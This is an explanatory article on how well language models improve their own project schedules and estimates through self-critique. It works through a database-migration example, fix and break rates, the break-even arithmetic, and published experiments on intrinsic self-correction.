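# Limits of self-critique when language models review their own schedules and estimates

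## What a second pass is, and what it is asked to correct

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draw up a project schedule or estimate how long a job will take, and it can review its own answer when asked. The original answer is the *first pass*. The review, together with any resulting revision, is the *second pass*. Requesting a second pass takes little more than a sentence of typing, and people do it hoping for a more realistic plan. How reasonable that hope is depends largely on what is wrong with the original plan.

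Suppose a company wants to move its customer records into a new database. The brief names three tasks: design, migration (copying the records across) and testing. It adds one rule, that testing needs the finished migration. The model produces this schedule, counted in working days:

| Task | Estimate | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 days | day 1 | day 6 |
| Migration | 5 days | day 7 | day 11 |
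| Testing | 6 days | day 10 | day 15 |

The schedule has three faults, which differ in what a reviewer needs in order to notice them. One is that testing starts on day 10, although the migration runs until the end of day 11. Anyone can see this clash by comparing the schedule with the brief, even without knowing anything about databases. A requirement that a reviewer can verify from the plan and the task description alone is a *checkable constraint*. Meeting this one moves testing to days 12 to 17, so the project ends two days later.

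An approval is also missing. The company's security officer has to sign off the design before anyone copies customer records, but the brief does not mention this. The model may add the step anyway, since many organisations have such a rule and plenty of training text presumably describes one, but it may not. If the rule is unique to this company, rereading the brief will not reveal it.

The durations are also too short. Suppose the team ends up spending 9 days on design, 12 on the migration and 9 on testing, for a total of 30 days instead of the scheduled 17. Those figures do not exist when the model writes the schedule. The model may have learned in training that software projects run late, and it may lengthen every task for that reason. But the brief and the schedule do not establish whether these particular tasks need more time, or how much.

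The planning fallacy is people's tendency to expect their own tasks to take less time than they do, even when similar tasks have overrun before. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes such underestimates as frequent. This does not show that language models err in the same direction or for the same reasons.

The usual reason for expecting a second pass to fix what the first got wrong is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the hypothesis behind much of the research on self-correction. It is plainly true for some problems. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. Finding the combination can be very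 hard, but checking a proposed one is simple. The overlap between migration and testing is also easy to check, because the model only has to compare two dates. But to check whether 5 days is enough for the migration, the model has to estimate the migration again, using the same knowledge that gave it 5 days the first time.

### What would count as an improvement

Removing an overlap clearly improves a schedule. It is harder to say what makes an estimate better, because an estimate can be wrong in more than one way.

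*Bias* is a consistent tendency to be too high or too low. All three estimates in the example are biased low, since the team needed more time than each one allowed. *Discrimination* is how well estimates separate long tasks from short ones, or successes from failures. The schedule also discriminates poorly, because it gives the migration the fewest days and the migration took the most. A reviser who noticed only the bias might add a few days to every task and still leave the migration with the shortest estimate.

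*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a model gives each of a hundred projects an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and about eighty do, its probabilities are well calibrated. They may still be useless for choosing between projects, because a model that gives every project the same probability does not discriminate between them.

A second pass can also produce only *rewording*, which changes the text of a plan but not its dates, durations, probabilities, tasks or order. The second version of the database schedule might call testing "a comprehensive validation phase" and add a paragraph about risk, while testing still starts on day 10 and lasts 6 days. A reader who compares only the prose could easily mistake this for progress. A later finishing date can also mislead. Removing the overlap moves the end of the project from day 15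 to day 17, which looks more cautious, but the three durations are as short as before.

### Forms of second pass

The simplest second pass is a request, in the same conversation, for the model to check its answer. The model rereads the question and its reply, then writes a new version without first stating what was wrong. Kamoi and colleagues call this direct refinement. It leaves little record of the review, so if testing still begins on day 10 in the new version, a reader cannot tell whether the model missed the clash or never looked for one.

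A second pass can be split into a critique and a revision. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to answer a question, then to review its answer, and then to answer the original question again using the review. Separating the steps makes it possible to see which one failed, since a model may overlook the clash of dates, or describe it correctly and then fail to move testing.

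The wording of the review prompt matters a good deal. One of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried told the model that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", which lets the model conclude that nothing needs changing. Many requests in practice are less neutral. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of its programming assistant Claude Code, warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. This is practical advice from a vendor, not an experimental result, but it applies directly to schedules, because asking a model what is wrong with a sound estimate of 6 days invites it to change the estimate.

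Critique and revision can also run in a loop. The best-known version is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a single model writes a draft, comments on it, and revises it using the comments. Each new prompt includes all the earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the comments signal that no more work is needed. In the second case, stopping depends on the model's own assessment of its draft. A model that finds no problem with the 5-day migration will stop there, and one that always finds something to criticize will keep revising until the rounds run out.

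The remaining form moves the review into a fresh conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) gave a model finished code and text with a standard review prompt and none of the conversation that had produced them. The idea is that a model tends to stand by its earlier reasoning when it can see it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides some support. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier answer, and most of the models corrected it far more often when it appeared to come from the user. These errors were planted, however. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made themselves as somebody else's, the models caught only a small share.

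In Song's own results, a fresh session did better than a repeated review in the old session, but it no longer had a clear lead over a single review in the old session once Song excluded one batch of records of doubtful origin. The study is a preprint by one author, and the task was to find planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Some of those errors were internal contradictions, which are similar to a clash of dates, but the study did not test whether a fresh reviewer would estimate 12 days for the migration.

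Song's fresh reviewer saw only the finished work, not the original request. A reviewer who checked a schedule this way could only guess at the rule that testing requires the finished migration, because that rule is in the brief.

### Intrinsic self-critique and external feedback

*Intrinsic self-critique* is a second pass in which the same model judges and revises its answer using only the original material and its own abilities. Huang and colleagues introduced the idea as intrinsic self-correction. *External feedback* is information from outside the model about whether the answer is right. For the database schedule, it might be a short program that compares start and end dates, a question from the security officer about the missing approval, or the company's records of how long its previous migrations took.

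All the forms of second pass described above can be intrinsic. A review in a fresh conversation qualifies if the same model does it and receives only the original material. A review by a different model does not. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that such a reviewer catches partly different errors, which may be useful, but Kamoi and colleagues point out that this kind of review cannot show whether a model can improve its own answers. Methods described as "self-improvement" are not always intrinsic either. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, uses the term even for methods that rely on outside verifiers or critics, provided that the process runs without people.

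The request for a second pass can also introduce new information. "Check that the plan includes the security officer's approval" doesn't test whether the model would have remembered the approval, because the person asking has just mentioned it. Huang et al. and Kamoi et al. recommend putting everything helpful into the first prompt. If the second pass still improves the answer, the improvement comes from the revising and not from better instructions.

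A less obvious way to break the rule is to use the answer key to decide when revision stops. Suppose an experimenter checks each of the model's answers to a set of math problems against the key, stops if it is right, and asks for another try if it is wrong. Only wrong answers are then revised, so the score can't fall, even if the model revises at random. Because the experimenter does the judging, the procedure doesn't test whether the model can judge its own answers, which was the purpose of the second pass.

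Researchers call such a source of known answers an oracle. Huang and colleagues argue that results obtained with an oracle reflect the oracle and not the model's ability to correct itself. These results can still serve as an upper limit. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that a model that fails to improve with an oracle's help will not improve without one. Nobody reviewing a schedule has an oracle, and the correct durations are known only once the project is finished.

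The limits of intrinsic self-critique are also easiest to see here. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing. Such gaps include a house rule about approvals that the model has never come across and the pace at which this particular team works.

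### How the view of self-critique has changed

Early reports on self-critique were optimistic. In March 2023 Madaan and colleagues reported that people and automatic measures preferred the output of Self-Refine on tasks ranging from dialogue to code. They reported almost no gains in mathematics, because the models could not tell whether a solution contained an error, and ChatGPT nearly always commented that everything looked good. In the same month Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model attempt a task, write a note on what had gone wrong and try again with the note in view. This worked well, but much of the error feedback came from outside the model, either from running code or from comparison with the correct answer. In October Huang and colleagues tested models without access to the correct answers and found that a second pass often made their performance on reasoning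 questions worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing success from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

Results since then have been mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without external help, though they are steadier with it. Stav and colleagues found the most consistent gains on the logical formulas, where a model can verify an answer step by step, and little or no gain on tasks that required neither verification nor much reasoning. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports large improvements, without an outside checker, on formal planning puzzles, which are the tasks most like a schedule. In one of them, Blocksworld, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another, and fixed rules determine which moves are legal. Scheduling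 testing before the end of the migration breaks a similar kind of rule. But these puzzles only involve which moves are possible and in what order, so success at them gives some reason to hope that a model can catch the overlap in the database schedule, but no evidence that it can judge the 5-day estimate for the migration.

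## The arithmetic of revising without new information

Some answers are either right or wrong, such as the solution to a math problem or a schedule that must meet all of its checkable constraints. A second pass can change the score on these answers only by correcting wrong ones or spoiling right ones. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong first answers that the second pass corrects, and the *break rate* is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong.

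Suppose a model draws up 100 schedules and gets 60 of them right. It then reviews them all, with a fix rate of 30 per cent and a break rate of 10 per cent. It fixes 12 of the 40 wrong schedules and breaks 6 of the 60 right ones, which leaves 66 right. A better model might get 90 right at the start. With the same two rates, it fixes 3 schedules, breaks 9 and ends up with 84 right. Its total falls because it starts with fewer wrong schedules to fix and more right ones to break.

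Write *a* for the accuracy of the first pass, *f* for the fix rate and *b* for the break rate. A share *a*(1 − *b*) of the answers was right and stays right, and a share (1 − *a*)*f* was wrong and becomes right, so

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting *a* gives the change, (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. This is positive only when *a* is below *f*/(*f* + *b*), the break-even point. In the example that point is 0.30/0.40, or 75 per cent, so the second pass helps the model that starts at 60 per cent and harms the one that starts at 90.

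The condition is harder to meet when the model is already accurate. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate when a model starts at 75 per cent accuracy, and more than 19 times when it starts at 95 per cent. A model that starts at 95 per cent and breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. Liu and Meng independently derived the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*.

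The condition also explains how a second pass can break a large share of a model's right answers and still raise its accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports that a small Llama model broke 19 per cent of its right answers to school math problems, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. It started at only about 17 per cent, so it had few right answers to lose. With the same fix and break rates, a model that started above roughly 65 per cent would have become less accurate.

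Accuracy before and after a review isn't enough to calculate how often the reviewer breaks right answers and how often it fixes wrong ones. In one of the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after review. Reitich works out that the model may have fixed none of its 9 wrong answers and broken 8 right ones, fixed all 9 and broken 17, or done anything in between. A reviewer that can't find errors needs a different remedy from one that finds them all but also mistakes 17 right answers for wrong ones.

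*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the two rates as separate abilities. Confidence is the probability that a model keeps a right answer (1 − *b*), and critique is the probability that it corrects a wrong one (*f*). Accuracy after revision is the average of confidence and critique, weighted by the shares of right and wrong first answers.

Prompts that lead a model to fix more of its wrong answers also tend to make it break more of its right ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced a neutral prompt with one that encouraged a Llama model to look for errors, its average fix rate over three tests rose from 29 to 49 per cent, but its break rate rose from 9 to 32 per cent. By the formula, the break-even point for those averages fell from about 76 per cent to about 60. The model's first answers were right about 65 per cent of the time, so the new wording turned a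 gain from revising into a loss.

These rates describe a whole set of questions. They don't tell someone with a single schedule whether it is one of the right ones.

### Repeated passes

If the rates stay the same from round to round, the formula applies to each round in turn. With a fix rate of 30 per cent and a break rate of 10 per cent, the model that starts at 60 per cent goes to 66, 69.6 and 71.8, and the one that starts at 90 goes to 84, 80.4 and 78.2. Both approach the break-even point of 75 per cent, and each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance.

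Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the general result. After *t* rounds,

accuracy = *L* − (1 − *f* − *b*)^*t* × (*L* − *a*), where *L* = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

As long as *f* + *b* is below 1, accuracy moves steadily towards *L*, wherever it starts. At *L*, each further round fixes as many answers as it breaks, which in the example is 7.5 in every hundred. The score stays the same, but individual answers still change, so a schedule that was right after five rounds can be wrong after six.

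To test the theory, Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next several. They tested eight models on eight question sets, though not in every combination, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They also artificially set a Llama model's initial accuracy to values between 0 and 100 per cent, and it converged on the same level each time. They call *L* an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it. When the review prompt was "Are you sure?", the Llama model's accuracy on school math problems started above *L* and declined towards it.

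They conclude that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". That seems too strong. A limit of 75 per cent is disappointing for anyone hoping for 100, but it is still well above 60.

The assumption of fixed rates is also doubtful outside their set-up. In their experiments the model saw only its latest answer in each round, whereas a Self-Refine loop shows it all the earlier drafts and comments. The fix rate can also change because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose half of the 40 wrong schedules contain slips, which the model fixes 60 per cent of the time, and the other half contain gaps in its knowledge, which it never fixes. The fix rate in the first round is 30 per cent. But that round removes 12 of the slips, leaving 8 slips and 20 gaps, so the rate drops to about 17 per cent in the second round.

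*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers some evidence of such differences. DeepSeek corrected 20 per cent of its errors in the first round and then stalled, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving and reached 68 and 61 per cent by the third. The paper's explanation, a hypothesis based on a few models, is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with about a fifth of DeepSeek's. The explanation fits the database project, where an overlap between two dates is a shallow error that a careful second look may catch, and an unknown approval rule is a deep one.

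Rates can also change in ways that are harder to explain. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of code repair, required a model to revise each program three times. When the model received current traces (records of how the program had run), 82.0 per cent of its programs were correct after one revision, 67.3 per cent after two and 69.3 per cent after three. These figures imply that the second revision fixed about 15 per cent of the wrong programs and broke about 21 per cent of the right ones. If those rates had held, only about 58 per cent would have been correct after the third. The traces are external feedback, so this isn't intrinsic self-critique. Without any such evidence, accuracy barely changed, from 68.7 per cent after the first revision to 70.7 per cent after the third.

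The mix of tasks also affects how well fix and break rates predict results. Reitich had one model redo arithmetic problems with another model's worked solution in view, then used a single pair of rates to predict the results on new problems. The predictions were off by less than one percentage point when the mix of difficulty stayed the same, but by about seven points on average when all the problems had the same difficulty level. Applying rates from math problems to schedules is therefore risky.

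### When the answer is a number

Duration estimates are rarely exactly right, so fix and break rates are a poor way to score revisions to them. If a job takes 12 days, estimates of 5 and 11 days are both wrong, but replacing 5 with 11 is an improvement.

Suppose that the three tasks in the database project really take 4, 10 and 20 days. The model reviews its schedule, decides that software projects usually run late, and doubles everything:

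| Task | First estimate | Revised estimate | Actual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 days | 12 days | 4 days |
| Migration | 5 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Testing | 6 days | 12 days | 20 days |
| Total | 17 days | 34 days | 34 days |

The total is now exactly right, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The design estimate is three times too long and the testing estimate is 40 per cent too short. If each task starts when the one before it ends, the revised plan has the testers starting on day 23, although the migration will be finished on day 14.

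This kind of revision is a *uniform shift*, meaning it moves all the estimates by about the same amount or factor. It can remove bias, but it can't improve discrimination. Design and testing had equal estimates before the review and still do, though testing takes five times as long. Similarly, lowering every project's estimated chance of success by 20 points may bring the average closer to the truth, but it won't help anyone decide which project to worry about.

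Doubling also worked only because two was the right factor. The brief gives no reason to choose two over 1.2, and doubling would have made accurate estimates much worse for a team that usually finishes on time.

Bias is only part of the error in an estimate. If a model estimates the same migration several times, it may answer 3 days, then 7, then 5. This variation around its own average is *scatter*, which statisticians measure as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Averaging the estimates can reduce scatter, but the reduction is smaller when their errors are more strongly correlated.

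Take two estimates with the same variance *s*² and a correlation of *r* between them. The variance of their sum is *s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*². Halving the sum divides its variance by four, so the variance of the average is

*s*²(1 + *r*)/2

Averaging two estimates halves the variance if their errors are independent (*r* = 0) and leaves it unchanged if their errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1). Whatever the value of *r*, averaging doesn't reduce a bias that both estimates share, so if each is 5 days too low on average, their mean is also 5 days too low on average.

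For the migration, suppose the model's estimates average 5 days, with a variance of 4, and the job takes 10 days. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, or 25 + 4 = 29. Averaging two independent estimates lowers the error to 27. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them lowers it only to 28.6. Even averaging a thousand independent estimates would leave an error of about 25, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias.

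In a typical second pass, the model replaces its old estimate with a new one instead of averaging the two. If the new estimate is no better than the old, the scatter stays the same. Averaging requires keeping both estimates, and it helps less when their errors are highly correlated, which may happen if the model can see its first estimate while making the second.

### Whether a review can add information

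There is a simple argument that intrinsic self-critique can't work at all. The model wrote its first answer using the brief and its training. When it reviews that answer, it has only the brief, its training and the answer it produced from them. It has learned nothing new about the project, so the revised plan can't contain more information about the project than the model already had. The formal version of this argument is the data-processing inequality from information theory, by which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

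The argument is correct that a second pass gives the model no new information, but the first pass may not have used all the information it had. A second pass adds computation, which can expose a consequence that nobody had worked out. One example is the clash between migration and testing, which the dates and the rule in the brief already imply.

Some errors in durations are of this kind too. Suppose the brief mentions 200,000 customer records and a trial run that copied 20,000 a day. At that pace the migration takes 10 days, so an estimate of 5 days contradicts the brief. A model that overlooked this the first time could do the division on review and correct the estimate without new information. But if nobody did a trial run, the model can't work out the pace by thinking longer.

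Knowledge from training falls somewhere in between. On a second reading, the model may recall that old customer databases tend to be full of duplicate records, and allow more time for cleaning them up. That could improve the estimate, because the first one left out something relevant that the model knew. But the revised estimate would still be for a typical database, and this one may be unusually clean.

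*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, formally describes a further problem with repeating the review. It assumes that all of a model's reviews share the same blind spots and are otherwise independent. Under that assumption, repeated self-critique does not provide an independent source of evidence, and the confidence that builds up over many rounds partly reflects those blind spots.

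Suppose, for illustration, that half of all plans are sound and a reviewer approves every sound plan. Of the unsound plans, 60 per cent have a flaw that the reviewer can never see, and each review has a 50 per cent chance of catching each of the others. One approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50 to about 56 per cent. Ten approvals raise it to about 62.5 per cent, and further approvals cannot raise it above that. If ten reviewers each missed 80 per cent of unsound plans, as this reviewer does in a single review, but missed them independently, their approvals would raise the chance to about 90 per cent. A model's ten approvals of its own plan for a 5-day migration are therefore much weaker evidence than approvals from ten people who would each overlook different things.

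### Whether checking is easier than generating

A second look can correct an error only if the model is able to find it. Self-review could work if recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This seems true of schedules, because a planner has to satisfy all the rules at once while a reviewer can check them one at a time. Kamoi and colleagues mention being able to break an answer into parts like this as one of the conditions that favour self-correction.

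Stav and colleagues' results on logical formulas support the optimistic case. The second pass removed about two thirds of the initial errors on average, and each model turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1 per cent of all cases. On the other question sets for which they counted such changes, the figure reached 13.25 per cent. They also had two language models rate the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark by how easily their answers could be verified. Subtasks with higher ratings tended to gain more from a second pass, but so did those that needed more reasoning.

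Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has challenged the idea that language models should find it easier to check a plan than to produce one. Computer scientists call checking easier because a checking program needs fewer steps than a program that searches for a solution. But a language model generates its verdict on a plan in much the same way as it generated the plan, without running a checking program. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) describes what models do as "approximate retrieval" and argues that a task's computational complexity should therefore make no difference to them.

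They had GPT-4 write and judge plans for the block-stacking puzzles of Blocksworld. GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 final plans that were valid, but also 38 of the 45 that were not. The second figure probably exaggerates how easily it approved bad plans, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, and the count leaves out invalid plans it had correctly rejected along the way. Even so, 38 of the 92 plans it approved were invalid, on puzzles where checking only requires following each move and applying a few fixed rules. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a later paper from the group, reports that models that checked their own work often did worse than models that simply answered, while reliable outside checkers helped considerably.

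Recognising an error takes the same work whoever made it, yet the models Tsui tested corrected planted errors more often when the errors seemed to come from the user. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes the same blind spot.

The objection refutes the claim that checking *must* be easier for a language model, but it is less convincing as a claim that the difficulty of checking makes no difference. The 2023 experiment used one model, and newer models have improved their answers through self-critique both on logical formulas and on Blocksworld itself. A model that writes out each step of a check is also closer to running a checking program than one that gives an immediate verdict. Only testing can show whether a particular model can check a particular kind of schedule, and even a perfect checker of rules could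 not judge a duration that no rule determines.

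## Experiments on questions with known answers

When a question has a known answer, an experimenter can count how many wrong answers a model corrects on review and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones. This is harder to do for a project plan, so most research on self-critique uses math problems, logic puzzles and quiz questions. Such questions either contain everything needed to answer them or ask for facts that a model may have learned in training. They are a reasonable stand-in for checking the dates and rules in a schedule, but a poor one for estimating how long the work will take.

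### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues picked three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. They used 1,319 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that required the models to combine several facts from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all of these, while GPT-4 answered 200 from each of the two larger sets and all 100 from HotpotQA. Each model then critiqued and revised its answers up to twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

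| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

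Without the answer key, no score after review is higher than the initial score. All six scores rise when the key is used to keep right answers from being revised.

The answer key alone could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. Someone who learned that their first choice was wrong, and then guessed at random from the remaining options up to two more times, would correct about half of their errors. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 per cent to about 88, close to the 89.7 it reached.

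The most striking drop in accuracy was on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the wrong options, which often sound relevant to the question, so a request for a review can tip the model towards one of them. The wording of the request may have made this worse, since one of the prompts they used with GPT-3.5 told it to find problems with its answer. But Llama 2's accuracy fell from 64 to 37.5 per cent on the same questions with a neutral prompt. They also tried three review prompts on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo. The size of the loss varied considerably with the wording, but no prompt improved accuracy.

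Two of their examples show how hard it is to judge a review by reading it. In one problem, a woman invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the missing quarter twice and got 9 bags. In its review, it wrote that it had found a mistake and corrected the answer to 12. In the other problem, it correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days. Its review used almost the same words to report a mistake, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Similarly, a project manager who reads "I noticed that the migration estimate was too low" can't tell from this confident admission whether the original estimate was wrong.

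A review also takes extra computation, which could instead be used for *self-consistency*, which means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's solutions to the GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7 per cent of the time. With six responses, the debate reached 83.2 per cent and self-consistency reached 85.3 per cent. With nine, the debate scored 83.0 per cent and self-consistency 88.2 per cent.

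That comparison is about debate, not one model reviewing its own answer, but one round of critique and revision uses three responses, so it can be roughly compared with a majority vote among three separate answers. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1 per cent after critique and revision, and a slightly different version of the model scored 82.5 per cent with the majority vote. For a schedule, the equivalent of the vote would be to ask how long the migration will take in several separate conversations and use the middle value, which would reduce scatter but not bias.

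### Comparisons that flatter the second pass

Some of the early gains came from giving the model better instructions the second time. In one task, Madaan and colleagues asked the model to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given words. Their first prompt did not clearly state that all the words had to appear, but the review asked the model which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran this, the review raised the share of words included from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. They then put the requirement in the first prompt, and the first draft included 81.8 per cent of the words. Reviewing that draft lowered the share to 75.1 per cent.

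Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems in several well-known papers. In one experiment on removing harmful content, the first prompt did not ask for a harmless answer. In parts of the Self-Refine study, the worked examples in the first prompt contained errors, while those in the review prompt did not. The RCI method used the answer key to decide which answers to revise.

They argue that researchers had been mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its own best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than what other methods would produce for the same effort. Someone who only wants a good schedule may not care about the first question, since a weak request followed by a detailed review can still give a decent plan. But putting the details into the first request would probably take less effort and, judging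 by the word-list experiment, might work better.

The survey does not rule out self-critique. Its main exception is Chain-of-Verification, a method that helps with questions such as naming politicians born in New York. The answer is a list, and the model can check each name separately, much as it could check each dependency in a schedule. Kamoi and colleagues also point out that most of the experiments used simple review prompts, so the failures don't show that a better-designed review would fail.

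### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can repair them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution for four of the five kinds, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. The annotators needed no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly.

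Five language models then had to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9 per cent of the time. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own solutions, was right at most 24.7 per cent of the time. These puzzles are simple, and in one example the error is a word missing from a sorted list.

Models reported errors in more of the flawless solutions when they reasoned about each step separately than when they checked less thoroughly. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. The risk grows with the length of a plan. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound entries, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless schedule with 50 entries has a 64 per cent chance of receiving at least one objection.

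To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its errors, Tyen and colleagues gave the program running it the location of the first error. The program had the model regenerate that step, up to eight times, until the result differed, and then finish the solution from there. On the swapping puzzles, this corrected 43.9 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7 per cent of the right ones. Right answers could be spoiled because some of them rested on a faulty step. Restarting from a random step corrected only 20.4 per cent of the wrong answers. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, given the exact location of the error, a model with 50 per cent accuracy would rise to 68.6 per cent, but one with 99 per cent accuracy would fall to 92.8 per cent.

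They conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck. A later paper, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), suggests that a lack of information about the right answer is only part of the difficulty. Models still struggled to locate a student's first mistake when given a correct reference solution next to the student's wrong one. Tayal and colleagues likewise identify the quality of feedback as the bottleneck, because reasoning improves when a separately trained critic replaces the model's own critique.

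More recent results on locating errors are more encouraging. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning in complete steps, with a marker after each. The model then identified the first faulty step and resumed from just before it. The study tested eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The models located errors more reliably in the divided reasoning than in ordinary running text, and the advantage grew with model size.

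When researchers used an answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, the method improved results by 20 to 40 per cent over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Part of that improvement came from writing in separate steps, before any correction. Without the key, the method still produced a net gain, while Samanta and colleagues report that existing methods could introduce more errors than they fixed.

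Their procedure leaves an answer unchanged if the model judges it wrong but cannot name a faulty step. The same rule would be easy to apply to a schedule, by accepting a change only if the model names the entry and the requirement it violates. Moving testing after the end of the migration would pass, because the model can cite both dates and the requirement in the brief. The rule would block lengthening the 5-day migration, since 5 days violates nothing in the brief. It would therefore prevent many pointless changes to durations, but also some that the plan needs.

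### Results by type of task

Stav and colleagues tested which kinds of question models answer better after reviewing their own answers. They gave five models logical formulas, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. For the formulas, the model answered, then checked and revised its answer in a single step. For the other two, it wrote a critique of its answer, then a new answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the review.

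| Model | Logical formulas | Extra Hard, open answers | Extra Hard, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
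| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

These results are very different from those in 2023. All five models made statistically significant gains on both the formulas and the open answers. The multiple-choice results were weaker. Two models lost a little on Extra Hard, and only DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made significant gains on either multiple-choice test.

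Starting scores may explain some of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. Most of them were far below GPT-4's 95.5 per cent on GSM8K, which makes the break-even condition easier to meet. But they can't explain all of the difference, since Gemini Pro rose from 97 to 100 per cent on the formulas.

Stav and colleagues also counted how many answers changed in each direction. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, show how much information a total can leave out. The first four columns are percentages of all questions, and the last two are calculated from them.

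| Test | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right both times | Wrong both times | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 74% | 0% |
| Extra Hard, open answers | 9.9 | 6.8 | 22.0 | 61.3 | 14% | 24% |
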